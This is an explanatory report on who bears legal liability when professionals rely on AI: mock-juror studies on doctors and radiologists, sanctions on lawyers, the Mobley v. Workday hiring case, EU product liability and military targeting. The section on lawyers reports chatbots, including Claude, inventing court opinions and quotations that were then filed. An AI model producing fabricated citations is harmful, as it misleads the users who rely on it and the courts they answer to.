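Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts usually appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case. The table shows the average ratings from both studies, where a higher number means a more reasonable decision.

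| Dose the doctor gave | Software's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 study, following the software's advice raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. A doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the software's advice was rated higher (5.09) than one who rejected the same advice and gave the standard dose (4.55). In the 2019 table, however, only the first doctor is liable.

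Tobia and colleagues concluded that jurors consider both whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor followed the AI. The 2023 ratings from US adults were consistent with this, but the effects were much smaller. Choosing the dose the software recommended improved ratings by 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier effect, and choosing the standard dose improved them by 0.29. When the software recommended the nonstandard dose, ratings no longer differed clearly between doctors who accepted the recommendation and those who rejected it.

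The German doctors were more lenient overall. They rated accepting nonstandard advice about as highly as accepting standard advice, which suggests that an expert witness might be forgiving of a colleague who trusted the software. But they all came from four university hospitals, and may have had less experience of lawsuits than court-appointed experts.

### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

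A chemotherapy dose usually has a published standard, but a radiologist has to judge whether something is there on a scan. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, from Brown University (2025), describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues on such cases. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or a sign of lung cancer and was being sued by the patient or the patient's family. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

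The researchers varied what participants learned about the AI. Some read about no AI at all, while others learned that it had also missed the abnormality or that it had found it. Some of those who read about AI also learned one of its error rates. The false omission rate is the share of scans the AI calls normal that are in fact abnormal, here 1%. The false discovery rate is the share of scans it flags that are in fact normal, here 50%. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the percentage of participants who sided with the plaintiff:

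| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The AI clearly weakened the radiologist's defence when it found the brain bleed that the radiologist had missed, but made no significant difference when it missed the bleed too. Telling participants the error rates helped the radiologist in both the bleed and cancer cases, but much more in the bleed case.

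The false alarm rate is highly relevant evidence, because if half of all flags are false alarms, a good radiologist has to reject many of them. Suppose a radiologist reviews 100 flagged scans, correctly dismisses 48 of the 50 false alarms, and wrongly dismisses two real bleeds. Only the two patients whose bleeds were missed have a reason to sue, so a jury would never see the 48 correct dismissals.

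The 1% false omission rate should be read with more caution, because a program that called every scan normal would have the same rate if only one scan in 100 showed a bleed. Participants may have thought it meant that the AI hardly ever misses a bleed, and so concluded that a bleed it missed must have been very hard to see. A lawyer for the patient should tell the jury how common bleeds are and what share of them the AI finds.

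Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes another experiment by the same group, published in March 2026. All 282 participants read that an AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed and that the radiologist had disagreed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read it twice.

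The second radiologist was just as wrong, and the patient was no better off. Participants may have given the radiologist credit for the extra effort or for forming a first opinion without the AI's influence, but the researchers did not test their reasons. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI also missed the abnormality.

Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, said of radiologists who reject a flag, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Ordering another test is safer for the radiologist, but patients with false alarms then get tests they don't need.

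### From a questionnaire to a verdict

The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the same case, so the difference between 56.3% and 72.9% in the brain bleed case very probably comes from the AI's finding. But the figures do not predict how often radiologists lose at trial. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with each other, while these participants read a short description of the case and answered alone.

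Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. A judge can end a case before trial if the doctor clearly gave standard care, so jurors might never get a chance to punish a doctor for rejecting nonstandard advice. Jurors' views matter more when experts disagree about what a competent doctor would have done, as experts often would about a missed finding on a scan. Those views also influence settlements, because both sides try to guess what a jury would decide.

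In every version of every case, the patient had been harmed, so the experiments cannot show whether following AI advice raises or lowers a doctor's overall risk of losing a lawsuit. For example, if good advice cut injuries from ten to five per 1,000 patients but raised the chance of losing each resulting case from 30% to 40%, the doctor would lose two cases instead of three.

### Lawyers who cited cases that did not exist

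Courts have punished many lawyers for relying on AI output. The leading case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which federal judge P. Kevin Castel decided in New York in June 2023. Two lawyers and their firm had submitted court opinions that ChatGPT had invented, with false quotations. Castel saw nothing "inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules give lawyers "a gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file.

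The main rule was Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which lawyers who present a filing certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal and factual basis. Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to LawNext's *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023), he also ordered the lawyers to write to their client and to every judge to whom ChatGPT had falsely attributed an opinion.

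Castel penalized the lawyers for bad faith as well as carelessness. Reed Smith's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* explains that he found bad faith because they had consciously avoided the truth and misled the court when it questioned the citations. He noted that the case would have looked quite different if they had promptly admitted the problem.

In March 2026, a federal appeals court said in *Whiting v. City of Athens* that no filing should contain a citation, from AI or any other source, that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified" (Reason, 2026). The court fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each and ordered them to pay their opponents' legal fees for the appeal. It did not expressly find that they had used AI, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026).

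A professional can also be penalised for signing someone else's AI-assisted work without checking it. Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?* describes a Kansas case in which one lawyer used ChatGPT to help write briefs and three others signed them without checking. The judge fined all four a total of $12,000. A loan officer or an insurer's medical director who signs a refusal without reading the file is in a similar position, but usually no rule like Rule 11 attaches a penalty to their signature.

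Asking the AI to check itself does not count as verification. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more false or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered the lawyer to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice.

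A lawyer in Oregon had to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs for AI-generated errors, according to KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, more than three times the 712 reported in December 2025 by Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The total is not a count of lawyers whom courts have punished, because it includes people who represented themselves and some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

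New cases have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. Some recent cases may not have reached the database yet, but newer models may well invent fewer citations.

The lawyers' cases differ from medical negligence in two ways. A court can punish a false citation even if it caused no lasting harm, because lawyers owe a duty to the court itself. Citations are also easy to check by reading the case, whereas a radiologist cannot look up whether a faint mark on a scan is a bleed. The rulings suggest that a court would have little sympathy for a doctor who never opened a guideline the software cited. They are much weaker evidence of how it would treat a doctor who examined the patient carefully and trusted a well-tested tool, and they don't cover lawyers who rejected AI advice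 that turned out to be right.

### What to write down

Doctors worry about being blamed whether they follow or reject a recommendation. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist expected to be at fault if they trusted a machine's assessment and the patient then died by suicide. Others feared the legal risk of disagreeing with a machine's assessment.

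The bind is weaker where there is a clear standard of care, because a doctor who follows it is usually safe whatever the software recommends. It is stronger in work like radiology, where the dispute is about what a competent person would have seen. Doctors cannot remove this risk, but they can leave evidence of how they decided. A useful record would include

- the professional's own assessment before seeing the recommendation, with the time,
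- the recommendation itself and the version of the software,
- the facts about this patient that favoured following or rejecting it,
- what the professional checked, such as an earlier scan or the current guideline,
- for an unusual treatment, what the patient heard about the alternatives.

Recording the reason for a decision does not have to take long. A radiologist might write, "No bleed on first read. AI then flagged left temporal area. Looked again: calcification, unchanged since 2024 scan." Unlike "AI result reviewed," this note gives a reason that another radiologist can check.

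US medical boards expect doctors to document why they depart from a recommendation, but it also makes sense to record why they follow one. Otherwise the file contains no evidence that the doctor thought about the case before agreeing.

Some doctors may prefer not to put a disagreement with the AI in writing, in case a patient's lawyer uses it. But the lawyer may still find out about the disagreement, since *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images. The lawyer would then have the AI's warning but no explanation of why the radiologist rejected it. None of the mock-juror experiments described above tested whether a written explanation helps the radiologist, though the result for radiologists who read the scan twice suggests that a separate first opinion might.

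Lawyers can keep a copy of each case they cite and mark the passage they rely on. The copy is some evidence that they opened the case. Some courts also require lawyers to label work they produced with AI, but a label shows only that they used it. Joe Patrice, a lawyer turned journalist, told KIOS that such labels will soon be useless because AI will be part of nearly all legal software.

### Is the present law fair to the individual?

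People who think current law is adequate point out that it has adapted to new tools before. Judges did not need a new statute to punish lawyers for invented citations, because the lawyers were already responsible for what they filed. In medicine, the standard of care can change as doctors' practice changes. Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on both chemotherapy experiments, said in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that the results contradict the common opinion that liability law undermines the use of AI. He still advised doctors to reject a recommendation if they strongly believed it was wrong.

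Many professionals accept this responsibility. In focus groups reported by Medical Economics (2025), 18 surgeons from the US and the EU generally agreed that the final responsibility was theirs even when they used AI. Radiologists seem more divided. In a European survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

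The opposing view is that the law places too much responsibility on one person. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a 2025 brief in *JAMA Health Forum* which argued that doctors face a "no-win" situation, because others expect them to rely on tools whose workings they cannot see, yet they remain fully accountable for the results. The brief warned that this could increase burnout and even medical errors. Gerke also wants the law to share responsibility more fairly by considering hospitals and suppliers as well as doctors.

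These views partly address different questions. Stremitzer's evidence concerns whether the law discourages doctors from using AI, but a law can encourage its use and still treat individual doctors unfairly. If jurors forgive doctors who follow wrong advice and blame those who reject right advice, doctors will have little trouble adopting AI, but they will also have good reason to follow it too often.

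The current standard of care could address some of this unfairness because it already accounts for the resources a doctor had. A court could consider that a radiologist had two minutes per scan, or that half of the AI's warnings were false alarms. But jurors can consider the false alarm rate only if somebody has measured it on similar patients, and a radiologist usually has to get that figure from the hospital or the supplier.

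## When do the organisation and the supplier answer for the outcome?

If a radiologist using AI misses a brain bleed, the patient can often sue the hospital or the company that built the AI, as well as the radiologist. The hospital let the radiologist practise there, bought the AI and decided how many scans each shift had to cover. Either the hospital or the company may owe compensation, sometimes even when the radiologist owes none.

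### What the hospital answers for

Under vicarious liability, an employer generally has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This gives an injured patient a defendant with more money, but the patient still has to prove that an employee was negligent. Many US doctors work in hospitals as independent contractors. A hospital is not automatically liable for their negligence, though it may be if it presented them to patients as its own staff.

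A hospital can also be negligent itself. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), an 18-year-old football player lost part of his leg after a doctor put it in a cast that was too tight. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital, partly because the jury could have found that the hospital had too few trained nurses checking the leg. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court listed four duties a hospital owes directly to patients. It must keep its facilities and equipment safe, choose competent doctors, oversee everyone who practises medicine there, and enforce adequate rules on patient care.

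Courts have hardly begun to apply these duties to AI, but the duties cover most of what a hospital does with it: choosing a tool, training people to use it, staffing the work and monitoring the results. Suppose a court finds that a radiologist who missed a bleed was not negligent, because the hospital allowed only two minutes per scan. The hospital would then not be liable for the radiologist's conduct, but the patient could still sue it for its own staffing decision.

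There is some monitoring that only the organisation can do. A hospital using the Epic Sepsis Model, for example, could have compared a few months of alerts with patients' later diagnoses to find out how many sepsis cases the model missed.

### Why Derek Mobley sued the supplier

Employers also answer for discrimination in their own hiring, even when they hand the work to another company. It is less clear whether that company answers too. *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading US case on this question, concerns software that many large employers use to handle job applications.

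The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out the allegations of Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards, and every employer turned him down. One of the jobs had much the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing for the same employer. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

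Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 but did not sue any of the employers. Workday replied that the federal laws on job discrimination did not cover it because it was a software vendor. These laws apply to employers and employment agencies, but they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In law, an agent is a person or organisation that acts for someone else and under their control, not an AI agent.

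Judge Rita Lin ruled on 12 July 2024 that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent. At this stage of the case, she had to accept Mobley's allegations as true. He alleged that employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday by using software that rejected some applicants and recommended others for the next stage. Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and then removes everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. She saw no reason to treat delegation to software differently from delegation to a person reading résumés in an office.

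Lin also worried that if the law did not cover suppliers, nobody would be liable for some intentional discrimination. For example, a supplier might knowingly sell a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. Employers who used it without knowing this would not have intended to discriminate. This is a good reason to cover suppliers in general, but it applies less to Mobley's own case. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. His surviving claims are for disparate impact, where a practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. An employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing how its software works, so Mobley could have sued the employers, although he would have needed to sue dozens.

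She rejected Mobley's alternative claim that Workday was an employment agency. Agencies find candidates for employers, whereas Mobley had found the jobs himself.

### From one applicant to more than 15,000

In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary certification to a "collective" for the age discrimination claim. This allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025). Unlike members of most US class actions, these applicants had to opt in. According to Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), they had until 7 March 2026 to do so, and more than 15,000 joined.

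Workday then tried to end the age claim. HR Dive noted that two federal appeals courts outside California had held that the age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue for disparate impact. A judge in Lin's district had held in 2017 that it does. Workday argued that the 2017 ruling depended on deference to a government agency's reading of the law, which the Supreme Court has since told judges not to give. Lin disagreed in March 2026, and Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, summed up the March order as "not much, carry on". That fairly describes what changed, but a ruling for Workday on this point would have removed the basis of the whole collective.

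The ruling of 22 June 2026 concerned claims under California's own discrimination law. Many of the plaintiffs neither live in California nor applied for jobs there. Lin let their claims continue because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Workday also argued that it could not be liable where the employer would not be. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that Lin rejected this argument because California law can hold an agent directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

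In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination, arguing that individual lawsuits would be unrealistically expensive (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). According to a later episode of Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they allege that the rejection rate for Black applicants differs from the expected rate by more than 18 standard deviations, and the rate for women by more than 15.

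Those figures would make chance a very unlikely explanation, but they do not show that the gaps are large or that Workday's AI caused them. If Black applicants and white applicants submitted a million applications per group, and employers rejected about 90% of the applications from each group, a difference of 18 standard deviations would be only about 0.8 percentage points.

The plaintiffs also point to quick rejections at night and at weekends, which suggest that no human read the applications. But an employer's own rule could produce the same pattern, for example by automatically rejecting anyone who says they lack a required licence. A supplier whose software only applied that rule would look more like the maker of Lin's spreadsheet.

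Workday opposed certification on 10 November and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings, in which Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". The dispute concerns three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another rates how well an application fits the job, and the third searches an employer's past applicants for people to suggest. Workday says two companies built them and each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It concludes that a court could only judge job by job whether it acted as an agent.

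Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence either way, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection have usually been rejected, whether or not the employer used the features. A better test would compare rejection rates for each group of applicants at similar employers with and without the features, or at one employer before and after it switched them on.

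Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, Workday wants her to dismiss the members' claims without barring them from suing individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, and Workday denies that it did.

### Does an employer control a tool it cannot inspect?

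Lin based her 2024 ruling on the job that employers had delegated. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, tries to give it firmer support in the general law of agency. US courts usually give an undefined legal term in a statute its traditional meaning. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of that law, one party (the principal) has an agent when

- the principal indicates that it wants the agent to act for it,
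- the agent acts on the principal's behalf,
- the principal has the right to control what the agent does,
- the agent agrees or simply does the work.

An employer that signs a contract with Workday and uploads job postings easily meets everything on this list except control. A supplier can object that the employer cannot see the rules behind a score, let alone supervise them as they run. On this view, the employer has bought a service from an independent business, as it might buy electricity, and does not control how the supplier provides it.

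Chang replies that the law requires the principal to have a right to control the agent, even if the principal never uses it. A lawyer, for example, is the client's agent even though the client does not supervise the lawyer's professional judgment. Employers can end the supplier's contract, reconfigure or disable features, audit the results and overrule individual recommendations. Calling the supplier an "independent contractor" in the contract does not settle whether it is the employer's agent, because courts look at the actual relationship.

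Any customer can cancel a contract, even one with an electricity company, so the power to cancel cannot by itself make a supplier an agent. The power to decide which applicants the software screens, and against which requirements, is better evidence of agency because it lets the employer direct the work. But whether the supplier is an agent then depends on what each customer could change, which helps Workday's argument that the court would have to examine its customers one by one.

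Workday's public statements make it harder for the company to deny that its customers have control. A spokesperson told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". If that is true, the employers have all the control that agency law requires, and Workday can win only by showing that they never delegated any hiring decisions to it. Lin's ruling is also hard to reconcile with a strict control requirement, because one of her reasons for holding Workday separately liable was that its tools were allegedly not under customers' tight control. Her reasoning is consistent only if agency requires some control but not much. Chang cites a federal appeals court that described the requirement as "minimal".

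The agency argument is weaker for tools that only recommend. Chang would treat the supplier as an agent if recruiters almost never override the tool, but not if they treat its output as one consideration among several. As with SCHUFA's credit scores, the supplier's legal position would then depend on how its customers behave. The plaintiffs in a January 2026 lawsuit against Eightfold, another hiring software company, avoided the question by suing under consumer reporting laws. If an employer downloads a free model and runs it without the publisher's involvement, Chang thinks the publisher is not an agent, because the employer has delegated nothing to the publisher.

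California's employment regulations have made it easier to decide whether a supplier is an employer's agent. Since October 2025, they have defined an agent, without mentioning control, as anyone who exercises a function "traditionally exercised by the employer" on the employer's behalf, including through an automated system.

### Two ways of dividing the loss

If an employer and its supplier both contributed to discrimination, Colorado's SB 26-189 divides liability in a discrimination suit according to each party's relative fault. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Suppose a supplier trained its model on biased hiring records, and an employer ignored warning signs in its own results. If a court found the supplier 60% at fault and the employer 40%, the supplier's share of a $100,000 award would be $60,000 and the employer's would be $40,000.

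The act also voids some indemnity clauses, which are contract terms that make one company cover another's losses. Chang is less concerned about such clauses, and expects suppliers and employers to negotiate who ultimately pays once the law has made the supplier liable. That may work between two large companies, but a small employer usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms. A supplier that can pass on all its losses also has less financial reason to look for bias.

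Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), a person injured by a defective product has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software as a product, including AI that customers use online. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it does not apply to any products yet. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

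Even that can be hard to prove about a complex model, so the directive helps the claimant in two ways. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume that the product was defective if

- the defendant fails to disclose that evidence,
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or
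- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose dosing software recommends ten times the right amount of a drug, a doctor prescribes it without checking, and the patient suffers €100,000 of damage. If the supplier refuses to hand over its test results, the court presumes that the software was defective. The patient can claim the full €100,000 from the supplier despite the doctor's carelessness, and the supplier may then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. In Colorado's discrimination suits, by contrast, the award is divided because of the other party's fault.

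The supplier might still argue that it provided only information. In 2021, the EU's highest court held that a printed newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The argument should be harder to make for dosing software, because the new directive expressly covers software and the program itself produced the wrong dose. But no court has yet decided how far the newspaper ruling extends to software recommendations.

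The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so a European in Mobley's position could not use it, nor could someone wrongly refused a bank loan. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims, including those against deployers. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Anyone claiming that a bank or employer used AI carelessly therefore has to rely on existing national and EU law.

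### What "a human makes the final decision" achieves

Suppliers often state in their contracts or instructions that their software only supports a decision and that a human makes it. This statement helps determine whether the FDA regulates a medical program, and it can support a supplier's claim that the deployer broke the contract by letting the software decide alone.

A contract statement that the software only supports human decisions has much less effect on people who never signed the contract. Agency depends in law on what the parties do, so an employer that lets software reject applicants has delegated that task, whatever the contract calls it. Under the EU product liability directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability, and a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. The statement may still help a supplier show that it did not expect anyone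 to use the software without review. That argument is weaker if the supplier's advertising promises to save recruiters most of the time a review would take.

A supplier may still be responsible when a human makes the final decision. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a biased supervisor's report can be a legal cause of a dismissal even if another manager used their own judgment in making the final decision. Chang would apply the same reasoning to biased software whose recommendation a recruiter approves.

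*Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, an October 2026 study by Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, examines one of these statements. A municipality was considering a recruitment tool that interviews applicants by chat, scores each answer separately and gives recruiters a ranked list. The supplier classified the tool as high-risk under the EU's AI Act but stressed that it was intended to support recruiters, not to make hiring decisions.

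The recruiters could open each applicant's answers and see the score for each one, but they could not edit the scores, change the ranking or record a different one in the tool. Accepting the list was therefore much easier than disagreeing with it. If 500 people apply and reading one interview takes five minutes, a recruiter needs nearly 42 hours to check them all.

Brännström and colleagues concluded that the intended-use statement both promoted human oversight and served as "a deferral of responsibility", whether or not the supplier meant it that way. They argue that a supplier that provides the information behind a decision keeps part of the responsibility for the outcome. They assessed the tool before the municipality used it, so the study cannot show how often recruiters would have accepted the ranking. One of the researchers co-owns the firm that the municipality paid for the assessment.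 But their main evidence is the tool's design, and a recruiter who cannot change a ranking has less control over it than the statement implies.

They suggest that suppliers describe the intended use more precisely and accept responsibility for particular parts of the decision. For example, this supplier could have taken responsibility for the accuracy of each score and left the municipality responsible for how many applicants each recruiter had to assess.

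How the municipality used the tool would matter too. If it were a first filter and recruiters never saw its scores, it would affect only who reached the next stage. If it replaced the video interviews and produced the shortlist, recruiters would choose from a list that only the tool had shaped. The supplier's statement would be the same in both cases, although recruiters would have far less to decide in the second.

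### Explaining a decision with someone else's records

The municipality would also have had trouble explaining the scores to applicants. In some cases the supplier had human assessors score the interviews instead of the AI. The assessors read the whole interview, while the AI scored each answer separately. The recruiters' screen did not show whether a score came from an assessor or the AI, so a recruiter could have told a rejected applicant in good faith that the AI gave them a low score when an assessor outside the municipality had given it.

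The law expects deployers to explain their decisions, but the supplier often holds the technical records. An employer explaining a rejection can see the applicant's score and its own cutoff, but it may not know which version of the model produced the score, which facts lowered it, or how the tool performs for older applicants.

The same gap affects lawsuits, because applicants cannot see whether an employer had switched on Workday's scoring and must rely on Workday and its customers to find out. In July 2025, Lin put part of this burden on Workday, which could exclude a customer from the collective only by showing that the customer had received no scores or had not used the AI features to screen anyone. Some useful records may not exist. Bot Mutiny reports Workday's argument that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. Graduation years could roughly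 indicate age where résumés include them.

A deployer has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. It can ask for the inputs and model version behind each score, test results for people like its own applicants, notice of any change to the model, and the supplier's help when someone challenges a decision. Duane Morris also advises employers to review their rights to audit the tool. If the supplier refuses, the deployer can still buy the software, but it will have to answer for decisions it knows it may not be able to explain.

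## Who answers for an attack planned with AI targeting support?

An army that uses AI to find targets is a deployer too, but few of the rules described so far apply to it. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and OMB's memorandum leaves out national security systems. US law also bars most claims for damages over combat, so a family whose home an American missile destroyed by mistake cannot sue the way Derek Mobley sued Workday. The main rules come from the law of war, and states wrote most of it long before software could propose targets.

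### Those who plan or decide

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, imposes duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military,
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it,
- refrain from attacking if they can expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

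Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The US, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but states widely accept its main rules on precautions as customary law, which binds even countries that have not ratified the protocol.

The words "plan or decide" cover more people than the one who gives the order. Switzerland once entered a reservation to limit these duties to officers at battalion level and above, but later withdrew it. On a more practical reading, each precaution is the duty of whoever has the authority and the means to take it. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, lists the people who traditionally take part in a US strike, including the five in this table.

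| Person | Usual role | What they might answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | Assesses what a site is and records it | Careless work, though an analyst who updates a general database may not be planning any attack |
| Targeteer, often the software's operator | Prepares a target and matches it with a weapon | Failing to make checks that were within their power |
| Legal adviser | Advises whether the attack would be lawful | The advice, since the adviser normally cannot order or stop an attack |
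| Commander | Approves or rejects the attack | The decision and the precautions behind it |
| Launch crew | Fires the weapon | Carrying on after realising that the target is civilian |

A commander is directly responsible for an unlawful attack they order. Under the separate rule of command responsibility, a commander can also be criminally responsible for subordinates' war crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The exact test of knowledge differs between treaties.

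Command responsibility, which holds commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they should have prevented, has limited use for AI. Software cannot commit a crime, so it does not count as a subordinate, and a commander who approves a bad recommendation answers for their own decision. If an analyst made an honest mistake, there is usually no crime that the commander should have prevented. The state is still responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation for violations, but victims seldom have a court that can make it pay.

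### Recommending a target and attacking it

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A decision support system proposes targets, ranks them or estimates how many civilians an attack would harm, and a person then decides whether to attack. The same image-recognition model could be used in either system.

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons too, which Just Security roughly equates with weapons that keep a "human in the loop".

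However, the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that suggests targets to a weapon's operator can count as part of the weapon, but a separate program that gives headquarters a list of buildings can fall outside the directive, even if missiles hit every building on the list. Whether the directive applies therefore depends on what the software is connected to, even though a commander who approves a list in seconds may contribute no more judgment than the operator of an autonomous weapon.

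The directive does not specify what level of judgment is "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. Some flexibility makes sense, since a ship's crew defending against incoming missiles has less time than planners choosing a bridge to bomb. But without a minimum standard, it is hard to say that anyone has broken the rule.

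The Pentagon does not appear to have revised the directive in 2026. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the bill passed, the Pentagon could no longer drop the requirement on its own. The draft covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so it might also apply to some decision-support systems, but it would leave "appropriate" as vague as it is now. Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

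Some military lawyers argue that Article 57 requires a particular analysis but does not require a human to carry it out, and that software might one day do it just as well. Even if they are right, the people who plan or decide on an attack still have a duty to make sure the analysis is done.

### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army was using an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for killing. The report, *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. According to The Conversation, another system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a marked man returned home, often to his family.

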